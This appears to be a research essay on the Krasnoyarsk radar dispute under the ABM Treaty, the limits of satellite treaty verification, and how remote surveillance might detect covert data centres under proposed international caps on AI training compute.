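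Katayev conceded the violation in his note of 24 December 1986, which checked in detail a speech that Robert Gates of the CIA had given the month before. Katayev was telling his superiors which American charges were true, so he had good reason to be accurate. In the extract published by the National Security Archive, he added that Soviet officials had given the Americans "numerous explanations" about monitoring space, which the Americans disputed, but he did not defend the explanations himself.

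CIA analysts had reached much the same view that year. Hoffman (2010) writes in *The Glasnost tours* that their secret study correctly identified the radar's purpose and why it was built there, which was to save money by being near transport. The CIA did not release the study until 2000. So specialists on both sides privately agreed about the radar while their governments still argued about it in public.

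On 21 November 1987 the Big Five considered what to do about the Krasnoyarsk radar. Six men, including Foreign Minister Shevardnadze, Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov and KGB head Viktor Chebrikov, signed the memorandum *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*. They preferred that both sides mothball the disputed radars at Krasnoyarsk, Thule and Fylingdales and drop their complaints. The Soviet Union could also extend a pause in construction beyond a year if the United States took similar steps at Fylingdales and agreed to talks. As a last resort, it would dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years.

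The six men never wrote that the radar was illegal, but they described the American charge, that it was an early-warning radar built inland and facing inward, without denying it. They then dismissed "all other 'accusations'" as untrue. By writing "other", at least in the English translation, they came close to conceding the first charge.

### The visit of September 1987

Two months before the memorandum, the Soviet government had let a group of Americans into the station. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who had been pressing Gorbachev to open secret military sites, arranged the visit. In February he had proposed inviting Americans to the Sary-Shagan test range to disprove Pentagon claims about Soviet laser weapons. Central Committee staff objected that the visitors would see how old the equipment was, and the Committee rejected the idea within five days. Hoffman does not explain why Velikhov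 succeeded with Krasnoyarsk.

The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* lists nine visitors: three Democratic congressmen (Thomas Downey, Bob Carr and Jim Moody), four congressional staff members and two scientists. One of the scientists was Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental and arms control group whose contacts with Soviet scientists had led to the trip. Hoffman adds that some journalists went too.

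They spent four hours at the site and saw several floors of the receiver building and two of the transmitter. They took about 1,000 photographs and an hour or two of videotape, and brought home samples of the concrete. No Westerner had been there before. Their hosts told them the radar was for tracking satellites.

The visitors concluded that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time". Besides the poor workmanship, they reported that the buildings lacked the reinforced walls, built to withstand a nuclear blast, that they would have expected in a missile-defence radar. This was useful evidence on whether the radar was meant for battle management, but an early-warning radar, which could work without such walls, was also illegal at that site. The group's legal conclusion makes sense only if a radar does not count as "deployed" until it is finished, much as Sofaer, the State Department's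 legal adviser, argued the following year.

The Reagan administration therefore saw no reason to change its view. State Department spokesman Charles Redman welcomed the visit as a small step towards openness but suspected it was meant to generate publicity before Shevardnadze's talks in Washington the following week. A year later, Secretary of State George Shultz told Shevardnadze that the congressmen's photographs had confirmed what the United States already knew.

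Shultz was less keen on a return visit. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from September 1988, Shevardnadze asked him to let Soviet experts see the new radar at Thule. Shultz replied that "what you see is not as important as what we say". He meant that the Thule radar was legal because a radar had stood there before 1972, and inspecting the new one could not confirm that. The answer was still awkward, because the U.S. government had spent five years refusing to take the Soviet Union's word about the Krasnoyarsk radar.

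The *Los Angeles Times* editorial on the visit suggested that the tour might be a way to acknowledge a mistake without saying so. The paper also reported that the few Soviets who spoke of the radar in private called it an embarrassment. The editorial's suggestion was a good guess, given what Katayev had already written, but the Soviet government went on denying the violation for another two years.

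### What Moscow asked for the radar

On 23 October 1987 Gorbachev told Shultz in Moscow that construction would stop for a year. Shultz answered that the United States would accept only dismantling. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* later put the halt in October 1988, which must be a mistake, since a Soviet official said in July 1988 that work had already stopped.

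At the same meeting, Gorbachev asked the United States to promise not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for ten years. He wanted to hold back SDI, Reagan's missile-defence programme. *Minutes of a Conversation between M.S. Gorbachev* (1987), the Wilson Center's record of his talk with Shultz, includes Shevardnadze's warning that there could be no agreement on strategic arms without such a promise. By 1988 both governments were therefore delaying the strategic arms agreement, the Americans because of the radar and the Soviets because of SDI. This gave Moscow a reason to keep the radar as something to trade.

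The Soviet Union turned to its last resort within eight months, in July 1988, when Viktor Karpov, the Foreign Ministry's chief arms control expert, publicly offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the treaty for another nine or ten years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*, he no longer asked for anything at Thule or Fylingdales, but he repeated that the radar was for tracking objects in space and did not violate the treaty. Reagan's advisers had discussed declaring a material breach earlier that month, and the article attributes the offer to this.

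Karpov was more candid in private. Over lunch on 24 August, during the review of the treaty in Geneva, he told the American delegation's leader, William Burns, that Moscow recognised the radar was in the wrong place. According to State Department records of Burns's reports, Karpov suggested several solutions. The Soviet Union could fit baffles to restrict the beam's angle so that the radar could only track satellites, and let American inspectors check this, or the two countries could run the station together. Karpov also said that Moscow might have to destroy the radar, but six days later he told Burns that he had no instructions to agree to this and that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed it.

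In a speech in the city of Krasnoyarsk in September, Gorbachev proposed turning the radar into an international centre for space research. Shevardnadze pressed the idea on Shultz in Washington a few days later. He said scientists from several countries could remove any parts that broke the treaty and use the rest. "Why destroy the radar if it could be used for science?" he asked. He still did not admit a violation, but he asked Shultz to suppose there had been one and argued that the Soviet offers would have corrected it.

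Shultz would accept a research centre on the site as long as the radar was gone. That month, Nitze and Timbie's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* set out for him his advisers' two tests for any settlement. The station must no longer be able to give early warning, and rebuilding it must take as long as the treaty's negotiators in 1972 had expected it would take to build such a radar. The United States therefore wanted both antennas and both antenna buildings destroyed, though the power supply and other structures could stay.

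The Soviet side offered to remove only the transmitting antenna, and Karpov argued that the radar was useless without it. Burns asked how anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union would not soon put it back. Karpov also suggested replacing the antenna with a dish, but Nitze and Timbie pointed out that Article VI covers all early-warning radars, and that some dishes can provide early warning.

Money was one reason for these half-measures. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1988) describes a breakfast in New York on 27 September at which Karpov told Burns that the station had cost "perhaps as much as a billion rubles". He readily said that the decision to build it dated from Brezhnev's time. According to Karpov, the current leaders would give any assurance that it had no missile-defence role, but they wanted to recover as much of the investment as possible.

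Pride also made Moscow reluctant to admit the violation. In October the government transferred the station to the Soviet Academy of Sciences, again without admitting a violation. A West European ambassador told the *Los Angeles Times* that the radar had become "very much a matter of 'face'", with the Americans determined to get an admission and the Soviets determined not to give one (Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*). Washington called the transfer unsatisfactory because it left the antennas unchanged.

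That December Gorbachev met Reagan and President-elect George H. W. Bush on Governors Island in New York. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from their lunch, Gorbachev said he thought he had ended the problem by giving the station to the scientists. Shultz had noticed that, in a speech Gorbachev had just given, the interpreter translated one of his words about the radar as "dismantle". Gorbachev smiled and confirmed the translation, but he did not say how much of the station would be dismantled, the point on which the talks had been stuck since September.

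Moscow fully committed to dismantling the station in September 1989. Gorbachev wrote to Bush that the Soviet Union would do so without conditions, and Shevardnadze announced the complete dismantling during talks with Secretary of State James Baker at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush, Gorbachev to Meet Next Year* reported that Shevardnadze also said Moscow would now sign the strategic arms treaty, START, without an agreement on missile defences in space. The U.S. State Department's *Preface* to its records of the START talks describes this as dropping the demand for an American promise to stay in the ABM Treaty.

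Moscow had been keeping the radar partly to trade for that promise. Once it was ready to sign START without the promise, it had much less reason to keep the radar, which was an obstacle to START.

Moscow did keep some protection. Shevardnadze insisted that the Soviet Union could leave START if the United States violated the ABM Treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disagreement Seen on Soviet Concession*. Gorbachev had wanted the United States to promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years. It never made that promise, but it stayed longer than that, until June 2002.

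### Did the leadership need four years to learn the truth?

On 23 October 1989 Shevardnadze told the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, in a report on foreign policy that while the government had been fighting to preserve the ABM Treaty, it had been building a station "as big as an Egyptian pyramid" that openly violated the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) quotes him as saying the admission was delayed because the leadership had needed time "to get acquainted with the whole truth".

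Newspapers reported this claim differently. The *Harvard Crimson* (1989) reported that Gorbachev's government had taken four years to determine that the radar's location violated the treaty. On the day of the speech, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that the government had taken four years to "sort out matters with this station". The difference matters because a government can know that it has broken a treaty long before it decides what to do.

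If Shevardnadze meant that the leaders did not know about the violation, the evidence is against him. He had signed the memorandum on trading the radar away 23 months earlier, and Hoffman calls his claim "dubious" for that reason. Katayev had conceded the violation 11 months before the memorandum. Karpov, who worked for Shevardnadze, had told Burns in August 1988 that the radar was in the wrong place.

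Shevardnadze also implied that the military had misled the civilian leaders about the radar's purpose. This may be true of his first months in office, in 1985. Officers had prepared the space-tracking explanation years earlier, and the 1987 memorandum shows no knowledge of how the General Staff had chosen the site. But the leaders could see the problem without knowing the full history. Katayev had based his conclusion on the antenna's direction and the treaty's text, and the Americans had been making the same argument in public since 1984.

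The claim that they had needed four years to sort matters out is easier to believe. Moscow spent much of that time bargaining, and Karpov's remarks suggest it also had to overcome opponents at home. Shevardnadze told the deputies that some people had complained that the decision to dismantle the radar neglected Soviet interests. The *Los Angeles Times* thought these complaints came from the military. Shevardnadze replied that dismantling the radar gave Moscow the "legal and moral right" to demand a clear answer about Thule and Fylingdales.

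Shevardnadze had a reason to prefer the story of a late discovery. In the same speech, he condemned the 1979 invasion of Afghanistan and said that he and Gorbachev had learned of it from the radio and newspapers (Shevardnadze (1989), in *Speech to the Plenary Session of the Supreme Soviet*). He could blame the radar on Brezhnev's government too, but Gorbachev's government had kept up the false explanation after 1985, and ignorance was its best excuse for doing so.

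### Why Moscow gave way

The best explanation for the decision to demolish the radar is that Washington would not sign START while it stood. Moscow first halted work and later promised complete demolition during talks about arms agreements. Shevardnadze told the Supreme Soviet that removing the station opened the way to START.

He also said it would save the ABM Treaty, and this was probably more than an excuse. The treaty was the Soviet Union's main legal protection against SDI, and the radar was one of the best American arguments for abandoning it. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow*, an editorial written after the speech, argued that Shevardnadze had intended to remove this justification for American missile defences. The two aims are hard to separate, because the Soviet Union wanted the ABM Treaty to limit American defences while START reduced its own missiles.

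The radar's low military value made it easier to give up. Work had stopped two years earlier, the station had never operated, and bad weather had damaged it. But this does not explain why Moscow waited until 1989, since the radar had been nearly as useless in 1987. Cost made the radar harder to give up, because Moscow would lose the money it had invested and also have to pay for the demolition.

The timing of the admission makes more sense if Moscow changed its policy on START beforehand or at the same time. The radar had some value in negotiations as long as Moscow demanded a promise on the ABM Treaty, but by September 1989 it was only an obstacle. The private Soviet papers on the radar date from 1986 and 1987, so this account of the final decision is based on the order of events and officials' public statements.

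The Soviet Union could have dismantled the radar without admitting a violation. Karpov had offered to do so in July 1988 while denying that the radar was illegal. Domestic politics probably explains the admission. Shevardnadze was giving the Supreme Soviet its first foreign policy report of its kind in more than 50 years, and he wanted the deputies to have a say in such decisions. The radar was a good example of what could happen when a few officials made them in secret. He told the deputies that it was important to admit mistakes and correct them.

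Openness alone cannot explain the admission, because in 1987 the Soviet government let Americans see the building but would not tell them what it was for. The admission also had a diplomatic use. A State Department official said that the more honest Moscow was about such matters, the more confidence Washington could have in it. That confidence was useful to Moscow, which was about to exchange missile data with the United States.

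### Demolition and a new radar

The radar was still standing at the end of 1989. *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (Los Angeles Times, 29 May 1990) quotes an American source as saying that evidence of dismantling had appeared only in recent days. That was eight months after Gorbachev's promise and just before he met Bush in Washington. The two presidents signed START in July 1991. It is less clear when the demolition ended.

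Russia later built a new early-warning radar in the same region, legally this time because the ABM Treaty had ended in 2002. *Voronezh-DM radar in Yeniseysk* (2014), a post on a website about Russia's nuclear forces, reported in June 2014 that the radar was almost complete and would probably start work that year, but it did not go on combat duty until December 2017. One of the website's readers had found the radar's location on Google Earth. The post gives a latitude of 58.5 degrees north, which puts the new station about 70 kilometres further north than the old one. It is still deep inside the country, where Article VI of the treaty would have forbidden it.

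## How far does the case show that satellites can police a treaty?

The Krasnoyarsk case shows that satellites can police a ban on large, fixed structures that take years to build. American analysts found the radar late, but still years before it could have helped a missile defence, and American governments had asked little more of verification than that. The case is much weaker evidence about weapons that are small, mobile or easy to mistake for something lawful. During the same years, the Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme that no satellite exposed, and the Pentagon mistook some weak Soviet lasers for weapons.

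### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

Under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter, verification was "adequate" if American intelligence would notice any militarily significant cheating in time for the United States to respond. None of their administrations promised to catch every violation. According to *The politics of verification*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, supporters of this standard reasoned that both sides already had such huge arsenals that only a very large effort could upset the balance, and such an effort would be hard to hide. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, described a "double bind" that would deter the Soviet Union from cheating on SALT II. Cheating small enough to escape notice would gain too little to be worth the political risk, and anything bigger would be detected in time.

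Brown had used similar reasoning in April 1979, after the United States lost two listening posts in Iran. The New York Times reported his estimate that the United States would need about a year to regain the ability "to verify adequately" Soviet compliance with the new treaty. He thought the gap acceptable, partly because the Soviet Union would need years to complete a programme that might violate the treaty.

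The Reagan administration changed the word to "effective" and wanted the new standard to be stricter. Eugene Rostow, its first arms control director, hoped for treaties that would leave fewer ambiguous situations, and the administration put more weight on on-site inspection. But in a speech in December 1987, Paul Nitze, Reagan's special adviser on arms control, defined "effective" in almost the old way. He wanted to be sure that if the other side exceeded a treaty's limits in any militarily significant way, the United States would detect it "in time to respond as necessary." The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988) includes a copy of the speech.

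The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes the purpose of a response as offsetting the threat that the violation creates. Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of the 2010 New START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, restates Nitze's test in *The New START Verification Regime* (2020) as detecting cheating before the cheat gains a strategic advantage. "Adequate" and "effective" verification therefore required much the same timing, and differed mainly in how much doubt they allowed.

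### How the radar measures up

Both standards depend on a simple subtraction:

warning time = time needed to complete the violation − time before discovery

Detection is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. The radar had been under construction for about two years when analysts found it. In March 1985 the Los Angeles Times reported that it would start operating in 1987, while other reports said 1988. By those dates the whole project would have taken six or seven years, so the United States had four or five years' warning. Even a working radar could not have stopped a missile without interceptors.

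American officials accepted that the radar had not yet done harm. Kenneth Adelman, the arms control director, told the newspaper that American security "has not yet suffered" from Soviet violations. The Pentagon had not decided to ask for extra money for decoys or manoeuvring warheads, which would have helped American missiles get past a Soviet defence.

The discovery meets both standards on timing. But Nitze's test also assumes that a government can act on its warning, and more than five years after the discovery the Pentagon still had no good military response. Better satellites would not have solved that problem. The case also falls short of what Rostow wanted, because American experts disagreed for years about whether the radar could support a missile defence.

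The case counts most against Brown's double bind, because the prospect of detection does little to deter a government that thinks it can explain a violation away. The Soviet government ordered the radar in September 1979, the year Brown was defending SALT II. Soviet planners probably expected American satellites to see the station, but they built it anyway because they had an explanation ready.

### Success or failure?

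The physicist Michael Lewis, writing in The Christian Science Monitor in 1985, counted the radar's discovery as a success. He argued that the negotiators had written the treaty so that cheating would become apparent long before it mattered militarily. He added that it was also important to correct a violation once it was found.

Dewey (1987), in *The Verification Issue*, a Heritage Foundation paper, took the same discovery as a warning. He wrote that the United States concentrated its limited resources on a few strategically important paths across the Soviet Union and missed the radar for about 18 months because nobody knew to look for it. He thought analysts would have noticed a new radar immediately at a known test site such as Sary-Shagan.

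The analysts missed the building site for about two years, but a very tall building had stood there for perhaps a few months of that time. The National Photographic Interpretation Center gave 86 metres as the expected height of the receiver, which was still unfinished in the second half of 1983. If it went up at about the same pace as the one at Sary-Shagan, there was little of it to see before the summer of 1982. The most striking version of this criticism, that a building 86 metres high went unseen for two years, is therefore an exaggeration.

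Dewey was still right that people had expected too much of satellites. The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), which two Ohio State University researchers wrote for a mock Senate hearing, said that satellites with radar had made cloud less of a problem. Four years later, cloud hid the receiver in the picture that revealed the Krasnoyarsk station.

The delay in finding the radar did little damage because the radar was so slow to build. The same delay could have been serious with a faster project, such as a site of the newer Soviet ABM system, which would have taken an estimated six months to build. Such a site could have been working for more than a year before analysts saw it.

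### What made the radar detectable

Six things helped the analysts:

- The treaty regulated features that a camera can record, namely a radar's location and direction.
- The station was huge.
- It stayed in one place. Analysts who missed it on one flight could still find it on a later one, and could then go back for more pictures.
- It took years to build, so there were many chances to see it, despite the cloud and the shortage of search flights.
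- The analysts already knew other radars of the same type, so they could recognise this one half-finished.
- The builders made no known attempt to hide it.

The rule about visible features probably mattered most once the analysts had their pictures. Dewey calls it a "collateral measure", meaning a rule that separates permitted from forbidden activity to leave less room for doubt. If the treaty had banned only radars intended for missile defence, the same photographs would not have settled whether the Krasnoyarsk radar broke it, because American experts never agreed on whether the radar was meant for that purpose.

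The negotiators could also count on radars of their day being large and slow to build. They had less control over concealment, which the treaty forbade, because the Soviet General Staff had already broken one rule and might have been willing to break this one too. Instead, it used a cover story, perhaps because a station of this size would have been very hard to hide.

### A hidden programme and an imaginary weapon

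The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, about six weeks before the ABM Treaty. The convention banned developing and producing biological weapons, but gave nobody a right to inspect. In 1973, according to The Spectator (1993), General V. I. Ogarkov (not the Marshal Ogarkov who chose the radar's site) set up a network of research institutes in defiance of the convention. *Vladimir Pasechnik* (Wright, 2001) describes secret laboratories disguised as a commercial organisation called Biopreparat. Several thousand scientists and technicians worked there on weapons that could spread diseases such as anthrax, plague and Ebola.

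Vladimir Pasechnik directed one of the institutes, in Leningrad. Nobody told him directly why it existed, and he learned that its work violated a treaty only after he left the country. A satellite photograph of the building could hardly have revealed a violation that even the institute's director did not know about.

The West did have one strong clue, a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological facility, that killed at least 68 people. Soviet officials denied any connection with weapons, and the National Security Archive writes that the controversy ended only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989, the same month Shevardnadze admitted the truth about the radar. Even then, according to History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010), Soviet leaders rebuffed Western protests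 while they debated the cover-up among themselves. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the biological weapons programme in 1992.

About 16 years passed between the founding of the network and the defection that exposed it, compared with about two years for the radar. Like the radar, the laboratories stood in fixed places and operated for years, so those features were not enough to expose them. Analysts had no outward sign to distinguish a weapons laboratory from a lawful one, and the Soviet government was working hard to mislead them.

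The Mershon Center paper contains a calculation that helps to explain the difference. It divides a missile programme into development, testing, production and deployment, and assumes that American intelligence has an even chance of noticing each stage. The chance of missing all four is then

(1 − 0.5)⁴ ≈ 0.06

This result depends heavily on the assumed chance of detection. If each stage takes place inside ordinary buildings and has only a 5 per cent chance of being noticed, the chance of missing everything is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent. The formula also assumes that the stages are independent. A government that hides one stage well will probably hide the others well too, so even the 6 per cent figure is too optimistic.

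Analysts can also see a threat where there is none. In April 1985 the Pentagon's booklet *Soviet Military Power* claimed that the Soviet Union had two ground-based lasers capable of attacking satellites, and included a sketch of a domed building at the Sary-Shagan test range firing a beam into the sky. According to Hoffman, the long Soviet effort to build such weapons had failed. Robert Gates repeated the claim in November 1986, in the same speech in which he correctly rejected the Soviet explanation of the Krasnoyarsk radar.

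American scientists visited the laser site at Sary-Shagan in July 1989. The Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel saw lasers like those Western companies could easily buy for industrial use, and a computer made of transistor boards wired together. The staff had never managed to get a reflection off a satellite. The hosts could have hidden something better, but Central Committee staff had privately admitted in 1987 that the equipment was old. Satellite photographs could show the site's buildings, but not how powerful the lasers were.

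### The violations nobody caught

The American analyst Amrom Katz had a well-known line about verification: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." SIPRI's study objects that this is true by definition and would be just as true if the Soviet Union had hidden nothing, so it cannot be evidence of cheating. The study also points out that no amount of evidence can prove that a state is complying completely.

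Katz's remark still points to the real problem that detected violations are not a fair sample of all violations. Suppose a state breaks its treaties 20 times, ten times by putting up large buildings and ten times through work in laboratories. If satellites reveal 90 per cent of the buildings but only 10 per cent of the laboratory violations, analysts will catch, on average, nine buildings and one laboratory. They might conclude that cheats usually put up large buildings, even though half of the violations took place in laboratories.

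The discovery of the Krasnoyarsk radar shows that satellites could reveal a violation of that kind, but one discovery is not enough to estimate how many others they missed. The record also excludes violations that a government decided against because it feared detection. SIPRI's study concludes that there is no objective answer to whether a would-be cheat must face a 90 per cent chance of detection or whether 30 per cent would be enough.

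The end of the Soviet Union provided a partial check on what satellites had missed. Defectors, memoirs and archives revealed the scale of the biological weapons programme, but the published Russian accounts of the early-warning network mention no second large inland radar that American analysts had missed. This is fairly good evidence that satellites could reliably detect objects of that kind. Even so, later disclosures can leave a great deal unknown. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes that a 900-page study of the subject could not establish why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons.

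### Why the INF Treaty added inspectors

The INF Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2007) notes that it was the first treaty to allow American inspectors on Soviet soil. The SS-20, the main Soviet missile that the treaty banned, had few of the features that made the radar easy to find. It was mobile and about 17 metres long, and Dewey pointed out that it would fit into a tunnel or a moderately sized building. Its launcher also closely resembled that of the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed.

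Even the number of missiles was in dispute. Belcher (1988), in *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, reported that the Soviet government had declared 650, while Senator Jesse Helms said American military intelligence thought there might be up to 300 more. Inspectors could count the declared missiles, watch their destruction, return to former bases at short notice and monitor the plant that had assembled the SS-20. But they could not search wherever they liked, because the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same right.

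Nitze conceded that the Soviet Union could hide some missiles. But he argued that it could not test them or train troops to use them without being noticed, so a hidden force would become less and less reliable. Inspectors would check the known sites, while satellites and other technical means would watch for signs of a hidden force.

There was also a political reason for the inspections. In *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, a January 1988 newspaper article, the former arms control official Halsted argued that Reagan's complaints about earlier treaties had persuaded the public that on-site inspection was essential. Halsted also warned that if inspectors followed up a suspicion and found nothing, Washington might conclude that the Soviets had hidden the evidence.

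### Evidence that outsiders can check

A government that is sure of a violation may still struggle to convince others without revealing its secrets. The January 1984 report on the radar contained five annotated photographs, but the CIA released none of it until 2011. SIPRI's study argued that one good satellite photograph might do more for public confidence than repeated appeals to trust the experts. General David Jones, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, feared that too much public discussion would put intelligence-gathering systems at risk.

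Commercial satellites meant that readers no longer had to take Washington's word for what stood at the site. When *Jane's Defence Weekly* printed its picture of the radar in April 1987, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that it appeared to confirm the American charge. The picture probably changed few minds, though, because Moscow had never denied that the station existed and the Senate had already called it a violation almost unanimously.

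A photograph was useful in this case because the treaty restricted where the radar could be built and which way it could face. Photographs are often less conclusive. SIPRI's study describes how General Bernard Rogers, the NATO commander in Europe, wanted to publish photographs of bridging equipment in Eastern Europe as evidence that the Warsaw Pact planned to attack westwards. The study questions whether anyone could tell from a picture which way the equipment was meant to go.

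The dispute over Russia's 9M729 cruise missile was harder for outsiders to judge. The INF Treaty banned it if it could fly more than 500 kilometres, and a photograph cannot show a missile's range. The Los Angeles Times had noted in 1985 that a cruise missile with a range of 300 miles (about 480 kilometres) and one with a range of 3,000 miles could look identical in satellite images.

According to Gottemoeller, the United States discovered the INF Treaty violation by monitoring Russian flight tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* says that American officials raised the matter repeatedly from 2013 and that Russia denied it. The Americans did not publicly give the missile's Russian name until late 2017 and released further details a year later. In Arms Control Wonk, Michael Krepon compares Moscow's claim that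 the missile's range was too short to break the treaty with its earlier cover story about the radar. Outsiders could see the weakness of the radar story by looking at a map, but to test the claim about range they had to rely largely on what American intelligence chose to release.

The INF inspections ended in May 2001, and The Foreign Service Journal (2020) argues that this left the treaty vulnerable to violation. But Gottemoeller writes that keeping inspectors at the Votkinsk plant would not have exposed the 9M729 missile, because Russia built it elsewhere.

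## What would remote surveillance see of a covert AI programme, and how soon?

Suppose the United States, China and other countries agreed to cap training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. If a country built a large new data centre to break the cap, satellites would probably find it before it was finished. They would often miss a small one, and they could not show whether a known data centre was training a forbidden model. On chips already in place, that training might take three months, or a few days at the largest sites.

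Several groups have proposed such caps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for agreements or for ways of checking them. Four of the eight specify a cap, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

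People writing about AI verification have also borrowed the term "national technical means" from the ABM Treaty. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods into three groups and uses the term for those that need little or no access to the suspected country.

### How big would the site be?

Developers train large models on thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. The number they need depends on how soon the run has to finish:

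chips needed = operations ÷ (speed per chip × utilisation × time)

The example here is a training run of 10²⁶ operations over 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) on Nvidia H100 chips at 40 per cent utilisation, meaning that the chips average 40 per cent of their top speed. An H100's top speed is about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision, which most leading training runs seem to use, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The H100 dates from 2022, but it is a convenient starting point because Epoch, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI data centres, converts all chips into "H100-equivalents".

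10²⁶ ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000) ≈ 16,200 chips

Koopmanschap and Barten use a round figure of a kilowatt per H100. Epoch adds 14 per cent for other computing equipment, which gives about 19 megawatts of "IT power". It then adds another 20 to 40 per cent for cooling and other overheads, so the whole site would need 22 to 26 megawatts. That is well within the 2 to 40 megawatts that General Smirnov gave for the large installations of the Soviet early-warning network.

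If better algorithms cut the operations to a third, the run would need 5,400 chips and the site 7 to 9 megawatts. The same project could need only this much a year later. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a fall of nearly two-thirds each year.

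The type of chip also affects how much power a given computing capacity needs, as Epoch AI's estimates for two working data centres show. *Huawei Horinger* puts a site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of IT power. *Google Omaha* puts a site in Nebraska at 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts, and projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts for the third quarter of 2028, presumably with newer chips. Dividing power by computing capacity gives the sizes below.

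| Chips | IT power per H100-equivalent | IT power for 10²⁶ operations | IT power for a third as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.1 kW | 19 MW | 6 MW |
| Huawei chips at Horinger, November 2026 | 2.1 kW | 34 MW | 11 MW |
| Google chips at Omaha, September 2026 | 1.2 kW | 19 MW | 6 MW |
| Google chips at Omaha, projected for 2028 | 0.44 kW | 7 MW | 2 MW |

Less efficient chips make a covert programme easier to see because they use more power for the same amount of computing. A country that could get only Huawei's present chips would need almost five times as much power as one with the mix of chips that Epoch expects at Omaha in 2028.

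The developer can also use fewer chips for longer. Spread over 360 days, the original run needs only about 4,100 H100s and less than 5 megawatts of IT power. The other side would have four times as long to notice the run, but the data centre would be much smaller and draw much less power.

Whether satellites could detect a covert run depends mostly on the level of the cap. A 90-day run of 10²⁷ operations would take 162,000 H100s, twice the computing capacity of Horinger, while one of 10²⁴ would take about 160. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside, so nobody could enforce the lowest proposed cap from orbit.

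Even the 19-megawatt site would be small compared with the Krasnoyarsk radar. By one estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a 10-megawatt facility fits in roughly 2,000 square metres, so this one might need 4,000. At the density of a 100-megawatt data centre in the United Arab Emirates, which covers 100,000 square metres, it would need 19,000. The radar's receiver alone would have stood about 86 metres high, so a low data centre would be much easier to mistake for a warehouse.

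### Construction

Satellites can follow a large building project well. Epoch uses free pictures from the European Sentinel-2 satellite, which are frequent but coarse, to work out when land was cleared and roofs were completed. It then buys sharper pictures or orders new ones. American analysts in the early 1980s had a search satellite in orbit only about a quarter of the time, so following construction has become much easier.

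Satellite pictures are good enough to give outsiders a reason to doubt a builder's timetable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows the Emirati data centre at Ajman from 2024 to 2025. Its builder, Khazna, reported on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. But a picture taken on 3 April showed that some of the foundations had not been laid, and in August the steel was still nearing completion. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

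Satellite images are less useful for finding a site in the first place. A picture of Ajman from May 2024, before Khazna announced the project, shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units, but nothing that pointed to a data centre. At Sentinel-2's resolution of ten metres, a building of 4,000 square metres covers about 40 pixels, enough to show that something has changed but not what it is.

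The features that identify a data centre also tend to appear late in construction. In the Federation of American Scientists' list of eight building stages, cooling equipment and substations come seventh, after the roof and the outer walls. American analysts could recognise the Krasnoyarsk radar halfway through construction because its antenna buildings had a distinctive shape from early on. A data centre might look like a warehouse until a few months before its chips started running. If the developer fitted out an existing building, analysts might see little construction at all.

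### Power, cooling and heat

A large data centre usually needs a substation, rows of backup generators and sometimes its own gas turbines, all of which can be visible from above. At xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, one substation was known to have a capacity of about 150 megawatts. A writer for the Federation of American Scientists inferred that a second substation of similar size had about the same capacity, and the local utility's published plans matched that estimate.

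Colossus is also a small example of outsiders catching a violation from the air. xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs taken from an aircraft in April 2025 showed 35. After local complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones. The limit applied to large outdoor objects that anyone could count, so a photograph could show whether xAI had exceeded it.

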